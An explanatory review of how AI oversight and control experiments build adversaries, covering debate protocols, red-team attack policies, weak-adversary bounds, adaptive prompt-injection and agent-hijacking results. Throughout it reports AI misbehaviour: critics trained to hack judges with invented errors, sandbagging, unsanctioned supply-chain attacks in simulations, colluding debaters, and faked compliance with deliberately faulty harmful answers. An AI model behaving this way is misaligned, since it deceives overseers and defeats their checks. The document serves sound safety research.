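# Prompted and trained adversaries in AI control and oversight experiments

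## What an adversary is for in tests of oversight

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which a weaker or trusted judge supervises a stronger AI model. Researchers study these protocols because people increasingly ask language models for work they cannot check themselves, such as a report on a science they never studied. A test of a protocol needs something for the judge to catch, so the experimenter sets up an adversary, such as a debater who argues for a false answer or a model that tries to do damage unnoticed.

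Whether oversight works has become a practical question because developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including for safety evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) warns that human operators may then struggle to verify the oversight itself.

### Why experimenters need a stand-in

The systems that researchers worry about differ from the ones on their desks in capability, in motive, or in both.

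Researchers first tried to reproduce the gap in capability between an AI and its overseer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the protocol that most of this literature studies. Existing systems were then mostly weaker than humans, so nobody could directly test whether a human could supervise a smarter system. The paper instead gave the models information that the judge could not see, using their greater knowledge as a substitute for better reasoning. Later experiments often used short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Julian Michael, who worked on several of these experiments, explains in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that if a protocol lifts a non-expert to the level of an expert, that is some evidence that it would lift an expert further, where no answer key exists. With current models, an experimenter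 can also pair a strong debater with a weaker judge without hiding any information.

A motive to misbehave is harder to arrange. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) reports no confirmed instance. Models do misbehave in other settings. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But experimenters cannot count on such behaviour occurring in the task they choose or at the rate they need, and a model that recognises a test may behave well during it.

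Developers also tune their models to be truthful, which makes even a simple staged argument harder to set up. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, assigned one debater a true statement and the other a false one. They worried that the two would drift towards the same position and only word it differently, so they required each debater to reason throughout from a general stance that fitted its statement.

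### The players and their everyday counterparts

Suppose a mechanic tells a car owner who knows nothing about gearboxes that the gearbox needs replacing. The owner still has to decide whether to replace it. In oversight research, the owner would be called the *judge*, the human or model whose verdict decides a debate or sets the reward.

If a second mechanic argues in front of the owner that the gearbox is fine, the situation is like a *debate*, in which two models argue before a judge and each earns its reward by winning. With only the first mechanic, it is like a *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and no other model replies, though in many versions the judge may ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone who reads one chatbot's answer and decides whether to accept it is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.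 Experimenters use consultancy as the baseline that debate has to beat.

A *control evaluation* tests whether safeguards would hold if the supervised model were trying to cause harm. It is like a shop paying people to try to steal from it. The hired thieves are the *red team*, and the staff who install the cameras and decide which bags to check are the *blue team*. The *attack policy* is the thieves' plan, for example to take one small item per visit and only when there is a queue. In the AI version, the attack policy is the behaviour that the red team gives the model playing the adversary. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says in its textbook that a control evaluation turns the abstract question of whether a scheming AI would be safe into the measurable question of whether the red team can construct a model that gets past the safeguards.

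Developers want an answer because their present argument for safety will not hold for more capable models. According to the talk *AI Control Safety Cases*, AI companies now argue implicitly that their models are safe because they lack dangerous capabilities. The companies run capability tests and conclude that a model could not give meaningful help with, for instance, a biological weapon. Once a model could give such help, the argument has to rest on the safeguards, and therefore on the tests of those safeguards.

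### The 2018 debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei gave their game five rules:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: each agent maximises its own probability of winning, at the other's expense.

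"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of considerations for either place. Each reply attacks the weakest point of the previous one, until the debate reaches a point that the judge can settle.

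The argument depends on the empirical claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that claim is true, the hope is that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own).

They support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. Replace the human with a fast algorithm *H* that outputs 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". With no debate, the answer to a question *q* is whatever *H*(*q*) gives. If Alice may offer an argument *x*, the judge can confirm any answer for which a checkable argument exists: ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. If Bob may reply with *y*, the condition becomes

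∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that Alice wins if she has some argument that survives every possible reply. As the rounds multiply, the problems that the judge can settle grow from the class NP to the much larger class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in any game of polynomial length. The symbol ∀ is where the adversary enters. Bob, in the formula, never overlooks a refutation. A real critic tries a few replies, and when it misses the one that works, a false argument stands that the formula would have thrown out.

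Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. Two copies of one model play each other, the judge's verdicts serve as reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model after each round (self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs). After training, the model answers questions without a debate. The adversary gets stronger during training because, as Alice improves, Bob has to improve to keep winning. They also describe a bad cycle that can arise, in which both agents become honest, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then the first to lie again wins. A companion proposal from the same year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), leaves open whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

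According to Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, most existing public experiments use debate as an evaluation, testing whether a judge who reads a debate reaches a better verdict, and few use it as a training reward. Carro and colleagues, for instance, ran all their debates with existing models, without training them further. The exceptions include *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Whether an experiment includes training affects what its results show. Michael says in his talk that the field can show supervisors becoming more accurate, but that the aim is for supervision to make models more truthful.

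In the game proposed in the 2018 paper, no player has to lie. Each chooses its own answer, and the paper counts it as an advantage that no adversary is rewarded specifically for fooling the human. The paper's experiment, however, assigns one player to be honest and the other to lie. The paper's reason is that if the honest player beats "any liar", then honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to optimal play would become honest.

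In the experiment, two players saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels to the judge, a small image classifier that saw nothing else. The players chose each pixel by searching 10,000 simulated continuations of the game, with full access to the judge. The liar played nine games per image, one for each false digit, and won if any of the nine lies succeeded. The honest player still won on 88.9% of images, while the judge alone, given random pixels, named the right digit on 59.4%. A language model given a paragraph of instructions to defend a wrong answer has far fewer resources than this liar had.

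### Three ways to make an adversary

The easiest way to create an adversary is to *instruct* an ordinary model with a prompt that tells it which answer to defend or what harm to attempt. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. It makes some outputs more likely only while it is in the model's context, and it can draw only on skills and inclinations the model already has. The effects of any truthfulness training the developer gave the model also remain.

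An experimenter can also *select* among a model's outputs. In best-of-N, the model produces N outputs and the experimenter keeps the one that scores highest, for example with the judge. This raises the share of winning arguments among those that reach the judge, but the weights again stay the same and the model is no more likely to write a winning argument on any given attempt. If the model writes a certain persuasive falsehood once in a thousand attempts, ten samples will contain it about 1% of the time, and a thousand samples about 63% of the time. If the model would almost never write it, no feasible N will find it.

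*Updating the weights* changes the model itself. A learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely, samples again from the altered model, and repeats. An argument that was rare becomes common, and variations on it become likely enough to be sampled. The model keeps this behaviour after the prompt is removed and carries it over from one question to the next. Arcadia Alignment concedes that selection on each question separately cannot show this carry-over, and suspects that reinforcement learning may favour "universal" *judge hacking*, meaning ways of winning the judge's approval on any question by exploiting its errors instead of being right.

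Trained adversaries are also used outside debate. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trained some models to underperform on tests, as stand-ins for models that do so deliberately. A blue team then had to identify the underperforming models without knowing the red team's strategies or training data.

Researchers call the strength of selection or training *optimisation pressure*. More pressure makes a player better at whatever the score rewards, which may or may not be deception.

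### Opposing an answer and misleading a judge

The word "adversary" covers two relationships that are easily confused. A critic who looks for mistakes in a proposed answer is an adversary of the answer, and helps the judge when the answer is wrong. If the experimenter tells a consultant to defend a wrong answer, the consultant is an adversary of the judge and succeeds only if the judge errs.

Some experimenters design critics to cooperate with the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree or disagree with the proposed answer, and both players can win together. They describe this critic as "closer to a verifier than an advocate". This design suits their question of whether an independent check helps a weak judge, but it provides little evidence about how the judge would fare against a critic with a reason to deceive.

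The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment has such a reason, though nobody gave it one on purpose. One player, Alice, solves a mathematics problem, and the critic, Bob, criticises her solution. A weaker judge model then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward *r* is the fraction of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*.

Bob's reward rises as a solution loses votes, whether or not the solution is correct. Suppose a wrong solution would win six of eight votes without any real criticism. If Bob points out the error and brings the count down to one, his reward rises from 0.25 to 0.875, and the judge is now mostly right. If the solution is correct and Bob invents an error plausible enough to bring the count down from six to one, his reward rises by the same amount, but the judge is now mostly wrong. The same critic therefore opposes the answer in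 the first case and the judge in the second.

The reward, rather than the prompt, determines which role a trained adversary ends up playing. Kenton and colleagues tried an "Honest Broker" prompt, which tells Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, and an "Incentive-Aligned" prompt, which tells him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. Both versions of Bob received a reward of 1 − *r*. When a solution is correct, the honest prompt tells Bob to concede, but conceding lowers his reward, so training pushes him away from it. They think that debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless the designer restricts the players.

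Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, consider this incentive to persuade a fundamental tension of debate. Irving and colleagues knew of the danger but kept debate competitive because they thought a shared reward for honesty would be worse. Nobody can define honesty well enough in advance to reward it directly, so two agents sharing such a reward could agree on consistent lies. A zero-sum reward does not entirely rule out this collusion either. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists as a limitation that its debate test assumes the debaters really oppose each other, when advanced agents might cooperate to deceive the judge.

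Forcing a model to lie can also bias a comparison in debate's favour. In the usual consultancy baseline, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that this probably makes consultancy easy to beat. Elasky and colleagues therefore use *open consultancy*, in which the model defends its own answer.

### Strong enough for which claim?

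Whether an adversary is strong enough depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. If the claim is that people judge more accurately after reading a debate between two current models with assigned sides, a prompted debater is the right opponent, because the claim is about prompted debaters.

The same debater is too weak to test whether a judge's verdicts can safely serve as reward over many steps of training. Players trained against the judge will have all those steps to find its errors, so the test needs players under comparable optimization pressure. Arcadia Alignment treats success under best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for success in reinforcement learning, which seems about right.

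A claim that safeguards would contain a model intent on harm is even harder to support, because the attack policy used in the test must be at least as good as any that model could devise. The red team may be less capable than the model it imitates. Although a successful attack proves that the safeguards have a flaw, a failed one is evidence only that they would stop attackers of similar skill.

The strongest claims about oversight hold against every possible opponent. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that, for certain formal problems, the player with the correct answer has a strategy that guarantees a set probability of winning "regardless of the second player's strategy". An experiment can test only some of those strategies, so any report of its result should name the adversary used.

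## How a weak adversary inflates a safety estimate

### One adversary gives an upper bound

Let *S*(*P*, *a*) be the percentage of cases in which an oversight protocol *P* produces the right outcome against an adversary *a*. In a debate the right outcome is a correct verdict, and in a control evaluation it is a stopped attack. The safety of the protocol is its score against the worst adversary it could meet:

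*V*(*P*) = min *S*(*P*, *a*), over all *a* in *A*.

*A* is the set of feasible adversaries, meaning those that could appear in the setting where a developer wants to rely on the protocol.

No experimenter can try every adversary in *A*. Suppose she tries one of them, *â*, and measures *S*(*P*, *â*). The minimum over the whole set cannot be higher than the score against one of its members, so

*S*(*P*, *â*) ≥ *V*(*P*).

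The test score is therefore an upper bound on safety. If the judge reaches the right verdict in 92% of debates against a prompted liar, the protocol's safety is at most 92% and could be far lower.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) made this argument about image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. They define a classifier's adversarial risk as its expected loss when every image has been changed in the worst permitted way. A real attack finds only some of those changes, so the measured loss is never higher than the adversarial risk. They call the difference the classifier's *obscurity* to that attack. A classifier with a good test score may have few weaknesses, or many that the attack missed. For an oversight protocol, the equivalent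 of obscurity is the adversary gap, *S*(*P*, *â*) − *V*(*P*).

Game researchers have long had to estimate such a minimum. They measure a player's exploitability by how it performs against its worst-case opponent, but finding that opponent exactly requires searching the whole game tree. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead trained an opponent to beat one fixed player, and the opponent learned to exploit even an agent built with AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game system. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three opponents by different methods and keeps the most successful. This tightens the estimate, but the paper still presents the result as a lower bound on what an adversary could gain.

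Several adversaries together can also do more damage than the best of them alone, because they succeed on different cases. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li ran three language models as attackers against AI agents. Together, the three found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single attacker. An adversary that could tell which approach suits which case would also belong in *A*, and its average score would be worse for the protocol than that of any of the three attackers.

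### Why more trials do not help

A measured score differs from *V*(*P*) for two reasons. If *Sₙ* is the score observed in *n* trials, then

*Sₙ* − *V*(*P*) = [*Sₙ* − *S*(*P*, *â*)] + [*S*(*P*, *â*) − *V*(*P*)].

The first bracket is sampling error. It can be positive or negative, and it shrinks as *n* grows. The second bracket is the adversary gap, which is never negative and does not depend on *n*.

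Suppose an adversary makes 300 attempts and the protocol stops them all. If the true failure rate against this adversary is *f*, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *f* gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect.

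The 1% limit applies only to the tested adversary. A better adversary might get past the protocol in half of its attempts, and the 300 trials would still have been clean. A run of 3,000 clean trials would lower the limit for the tested adversary to 0.1% but would still give no information about the better one.

A stronger adversary can find failures that random sampling would miss. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) imagine a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an adversary that deliberately searches for failures may find one quickly.

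How much a clean result is worth depends on how the adversary would have fared against a bad system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for tests that try to draw harmful output from a model, and the arithmetic carries over to protocols. Let *q*₁ be the chance that an attempt succeeds against an unsafe system and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After *n* independent failed attempts, the odds that the system is unsafe change by a factor of

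[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

If an adversary succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one (*q*₁ = 0.9, *q*₀ = 0.1), a single failed attempt divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If a fixed list of test prompts succeeds 0.1% of the time against an unsafe model and 0.05% against an acceptable one, the same reduction takes about 4,400 trials without a success.

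If *q*₁ equals *q*₀, the factor is 1 and a clean result gives no evidence about whether the protocol is safe. This happens with a very weak adversary, which fails against good and bad protocols alike. Kaur points out that it also happens with an attack that beats safe and unsafe systems equally often, so a high success rate alone does not make an adversary useful for telling the two apart.

### A ranking that reverses

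One might hope that a weak adversary at least ranks protocols correctly, since it flatters all of them. It need not flatter them equally. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Score against a prompted adversary | Score against a trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol *P* | 92% | 70% |
| Protocol *Q* | 88% | 84% |

Suppose both protocols are debates about a long document. In *P*, the judge reads the debaters' quotations and trusts them. In *Q*, the judge checks each quotation against the document and discounts any debater who misquotes. Checking lowers *Q*'s score by a few points against the prompted liar, because the honest debater sometimes copies a sentence carelessly and loses. The prompted liar rarely doctors a quotation, so trusting quotations does *P* little harm. A liar trained on the judge's verdicts learns to win with doctored quotations, which lowers *P*'s score by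 22 points and *Q*'s by four.

A team that ran only the prompted test would choose *P* and end up with a protocol that does 14 points worse against the trained adversary. The second column establishes only that *V*(*P*) is at most 70% and *V*(*Q*) at most 84%. A third adversary might bring *Q* down to 60%, so these upper bounds don't prove that *V*(*Q*) is higher than *V*(*P*). The comparison is more trustworthy if the experimenter tried equally hard to break both protocols. If the experimenter trained the adversary against *P* and then reused it on *Q*, the 84% is probably too high.

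This kind of reversal has happened with image classifiers. On a standard set of small photographs, a defence called PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy under attack in its original evaluation, and a rival method, adversarial training, kept 47%. When Uesato and colleagues applied stronger attacks, PixelDefend's accuracy fell below 10%, while the upper bound on accuracy for adversarial training stayed at about 47%.

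Something similar happens with defences meant to stop AI agents from obeying instructions planted in the material they read. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which revise themselves after observing the defence. Averaged over the defences, the best attack's success rate on one model rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a second model it rose by 11.5 points. Several of the defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of the adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks ran on only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, so the absolute rates are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary mix of cases.

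### Failure over many attempts

A protocol in use faces more than one attempt. If each attempt gets through with probability *f*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

In the invented example, *P* fails 8% of the time against the prompted adversary, so its chance of failing at least once in ten attempts is 57%. Against the trained adversary, it fails 30% of the time, and that chance rises to 97%. *Q* fails 12% of the time against the prompted adversary and 16% against the trained one, which gives chances of 72% and 83% over ten attempts. Even a 1% failure rate, which 300 trials without a failure can't rule out, gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in a hundred attempts.

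When cases differ, the formula should be applied to each kind of case and the results averaged afterwards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, and UK AISI measured how often planted instructions could divert an AI agent to five harmful tasks. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average success rate of 57% on a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. Applied to the 57% average, the formula would predict almost 100% after 25 attempts. The actual rate was lower, probably because the five tasks had very different success rates, and a task on which the attack almost never works stays hard after 25 tries.

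It also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the adversary. *k* may be very small if the developer withdraws the model after the protocol detects a failed attempt, but it can be in the thousands if failed attempts look like ordinary mistakes.

An adversary that sees the results of earlier attempts can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because *f* rises. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, attackers succeeded in 0–1% of cases on the first turn and in 8.3–19.0% when they had 15 rounds and could observe each response. Some of that rise may come from repetition alone, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would give a 14% chance of at least one success.

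### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Researchers on adversarial examples learned to distrust fixed attacks after years of seeing defences fail. Most papers proposing a defence reported good results against existing attacks, but other researchers soon broke the defence with an attack designed for it. Carlini and colleagues concluded in 2019 that a defence must survive attacks that take no account of it, but that this proves very little. Existing attacks have been tuned to existing defences, so they may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength. An evaluator should assume that the adversary knows how the defence works, and try as hard as possible to defeat that defence.

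Weak attacks have also made language models look safer than they were. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences that had been tested against fixed or weak attacks. None proved robust. In the tests with the US and UK institutes, an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed new attacks for this model on one set of tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. The improvement against the old attacks was real, but testing only those attacks would have greatly overstated the model's security.

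In oversight experiments, the prompted adversary is the closest counterpart to a fixed attack. A prompted debater responds to its opponent within a debate, but it does not get better at winning from one debate to the next. Experimenters can improve it by rewriting the prompt after reading the results, which makes the test somewhat adaptive, but few put as much effort into strengthening the adversary as into improving the protocol.

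Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing a defence with the same attack that its designers used to train it. A developer could make the same mistake by tuning a judge on transcripts from prompted debaters and then testing it on fresh transcripts from the same debaters. The judge may then do well only because it has learned how those particular debaters lie.

An evaluator also cannot assume that an adversary developed against another target will be strong enough. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones, but the reverse was rare. If the same pattern holds for oversight, a model trained to deceive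 an easily fooled judge will be a poor test of a careful one.

### Adversaries that are too strong

The inequality *S*(*P*, *â*) ≥ *V*(*P*) is guaranteed only if *â* is in the feasible set *A*. An adversary outside *A* can produce a score below *V*(*P*), which makes the protocol look worse than it is.

To prevent this, security researchers state a threat model, which sets out the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker with no limits could simply change the numbers stored in a classifier's memory. An attack that goes beyond the stated limits may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute a claim that covers only attacks within them.

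In oversight experiments, an adversary most easily exceeds the limits of the model it represents through its access to the judge. An experimenter can let it try a thousand versions of an argument on the judge before submitting one. A deployed model that argues once and never learns the verdict could not do that, but a model in training roughly could. The same adversary may therefore be too strong for testing a claim about advice to a user and about right for testing a claim about a training signal.

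A frozen judge causes a related problem. If the judge's weights stay the same while the adversary trains, the adversary may find a quirk of that one model, such as a turn of phrase that it always accepts. The liar in the 2018 digit experiment, for instance, searched against a fixed classifier. If developers retrain the judge regularly, or use a person instead, the same quirk might not work. Developers can check for this problem by running the adversary against a second judge that was not used in training. If the adversary wins only against the first, the low score reflects a weakness in that judge more than in the protocol. It may well beat both, since the competition that NIST describes also found attacks that worked across many models.

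Hoping that the adversary will not work out how the judge behaves is a poor defence. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret as part of a defence only if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A judge drawn at random from a large pool just before each verdict might meet this standard, but an unpublished judge prompt that stays the same for a year would not.

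Underestimating safety is the safer mistake when deciding whether to deploy, but it can be as misleading as overestimating when comparing protocols, because an adversary with unrealistic access may hurt the better protocol more.

### The honest side of a debate

In debate the score also depends on the player who argues for the truth. Write it as *S*(*P*, *h*, *a*), where *h* is the honest debater, who may miss refutations that a better one would find. The value that debate could reach with the best honest play is

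max over *h* of min over *a* of *S*(*P*, *h*, *a*).

An experiment uses one actual pair of debaters. A weak liar pushes the score above this value and a weak honest debater pushes it below, and the score doesn't show which effect was larger. The result is therefore not a bound on what debate could achieve, but it is still an upper bound on the safety of debate with that particular honest debater, which matters more to someone about to deploy debate.

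Using the same model on both sides does not guarantee a fair match. A model that its developer has tuned to be truthful may argue the true side with more skill, which makes the protocol look safer than it is. On other questions, a strict word limit puts the honest side at a disadvantage because the truth takes much longer to explain than the lie.

When both debaters become more capable, their gains may also cancel out. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* found that debaters' performance stayed constant as their general ability rose, while judges did better as their ability rose. The paper describes the debaters' constant performance as expected, because they oppose each other. This result doesn't show that the judge would still judge well if only the dishonest debater improved.

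The same doubt applies to the fall from 92% to 70% in the invented example. If the experimenter trained only the liar, part of the 22-point drop may come from the mismatch in training, and training the honest debater to expose doctored quotations might recover some of it.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model answers as it likes and the judge always believes it. Current models are mostly truthful. On a sample of grade-school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score over 90% for accuracy without providing any oversight.

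Their alternative, the *agent score difference* (ASD), compares what a model would earn by telling the truth with what it would earn by lying. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and *p*₀ the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an agent has argued for that instead. Then

ASD = log *p*₁ − log *p*₀.

If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs and need not add to 1. OpenTrust has an ASD of zero because the judge believes a liar as much as an honest agent.

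They tried the metric on 100 grade-school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as the agents, some with a calculator. They reported results using a version without logarithms, which equals 2(*p*₁ − *p*₀) and ranges from −2 to 2.

| What the judge had | ASD |
|---|---|
| A debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| No argument at all | 1.24 |
| One argument, with no chance to ask questions | 1.23 |
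| A consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

In debate, the judge gave an answer about 70 percentage points more credence when it was true than when it was false. In consultancy the difference was 14 to 18 points, much smaller than when the judge worked alone, so talking to a consultant made false answers more believable relative to true ones. Debate's advantage over no argument is modest given the size of the experiment, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call small and demonstrative.

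ASD solves the problem that OpenTrust illustrates. The experimenter measures the lying case regardless, so a protocol can't score well merely because the model under test seldom chooses to lie. But the score still depends on the liar's skill, and in this experiment the liar was a model prompted to argue for the wrong answer as well as it could. A more skilful liar would raise *p*₀. If it raised *p*₀ from 0.6 to 0.85 in the example above, the ASD would drop from 0.29 to about −0.06, and the protocol would reward dishonesty. With the honest agent held fixed, the measured ASD is an upper bound on the ASD against the best liar, for the same reason that *S*(*P*, *â*) is an upper bound on *V*(*P*). A clumsy honest agent lowers *p*₁, which makes the measured ASD too low.

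Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume current models can simulate misbehaviour "reasonably well". They offer some reassurance by reporting that, in debate, agents that were better at persuading the judge also had a higher ASD. But they calculate both numbers from the same judge probabilities, which may account for part of the correlation. The trend also covers only prompted agents, none trained against the judge.

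They suggest that later work should look at the worst ASDs a protocol produces instead of the average, because a single rare failure could be catastrophic. That would identify the questions on which a protocol does worst against a given liar, but experimenters would still have to build a better liar to learn how the protocol does against one.

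## Adversaries made by prompting alone

An experimenter can turn an ordinary chat model into a dishonest debater by giving it the rules of the debate, the wrong answer it must defend and the transcript so far. The model immediately argues for that answer, even though it might have given the right one if asked directly. But the prompt gives it no practice at winning debates.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind cut prompted debates from three rounds to one, and the judges did about equally well. The researchers suggest that trained debaters might learn to use the later rounds to attack what an opponent said earlier, which hints at what prompted debaters miss by not practicing.

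A prompted debater also doesn't know the judge's weaknesses unless the prompt describes them, and the description may be wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, told models that the judge was a person whose outlook conflicted with the models' own, then let them choose a side. The models often switched to the side that such a judge would favor. The actual judge had no such outlook and had been instructed to be objective. A debater trained on the judge's verdicts might have learned this.

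The instruction also leaves the model's honesty training in place, which Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledge may hamper whichever debater has to lie. They would like to repeat the study with "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to be honest or harmless. Later training can also override a prompt to misbehave, as Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 with the rewards of debate training.

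### How a prompted adversary fails

The most visible failure is refusal, and how much it distorts the results depends on how the experimenter counts it. Suppose an adversary refuses in 30% of cases and the protocol produces the right outcome in 80% of the rest. If each refusal counts as a right outcome, the score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86%. Excluding refusals gives a score of 80%, but this covers only the cases the model attempted, which may be the mildest.

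A debater may also concede that its opponent is right, or soften its claim until the two sides agree. Carro and colleagues guarded against this in their 2026 experiment by imposing general stances on the debaters. On one topic, the false stance was that supersonic aircraft had never existed, and the narrower claim in dispute concerned American aviation policy in the 1970s. Imposing a stance keeps the debaters in disagreement, but it may also make the liar less effective, because it could otherwise admit that the aircraft flew and lie only about the policy.

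A model that neither refuses nor concedes may still argue less well than it can. Carro and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly. They asked four models for their views on questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, repeating each question several times and in different wordings. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's view stayed the same across wordings. The models then argued both sides before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four had higher Elo ratings (a chess-style score based on wins and losses) when they defended the view they had expressed earlier.

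Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is hard, but the judge's own views may explain it just as well. In debates where both sides spoke at once, the judge's verdicts on a given question agreed 84.5% of the time, even when the debaters changed. If the judge tends to share the debaters' moral views, the side they believe will win more often even when they argue both sides equally well. When GPT-5 compared single arguments without knowing the models' views, it rated those written *against* the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. This makes it unlikely that the models put less effort into those arguments, although a well-written argument isn't always persuasive.

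Finally, a model told to deceive may only appear to comply. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that it is unclear whether such a model is trying to make anyone believe something false or just following instructions in a fictional scenario. They compare it to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, but if it keeps whining after the owner has plainly stopped believing it, it has more likely just learned that whining opens the door. An experimenter can run a similar test on a model by changing what the judge seems to believe and checking whether the model changes its approach.

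They also found that a prompt sometimes changes what the model appears to believe. In that case, the model is sincerely asserting a falsehood rather than lying.

This may not matter much for a test of judge accuracy, because a false argument can mislead a judge whatever the model's reason for making it. It matters a great deal for a lie detector, which needs examples of real lies. It also matters when the experimenter wants to know how a model with its own reasons to deceive would adapt to a suspicious overseer, since a model playing a role may never try to adapt.

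### Harmful answers that are deliberately wrong

Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, studied models that respond to harmful requests with answers that look harmful but contain deliberate errors that make them useless.

In the main test of what models prefer, over 80 models received harmful requests and were told they could refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving a faulty answer. The prompt included an example of each. Many leading models often pretended, but others, including GPT-5 and Kimi K2, almost never did. Models from the same developer could differ sharply. Grok 3 was mostly honest, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 tended to fake compliance.

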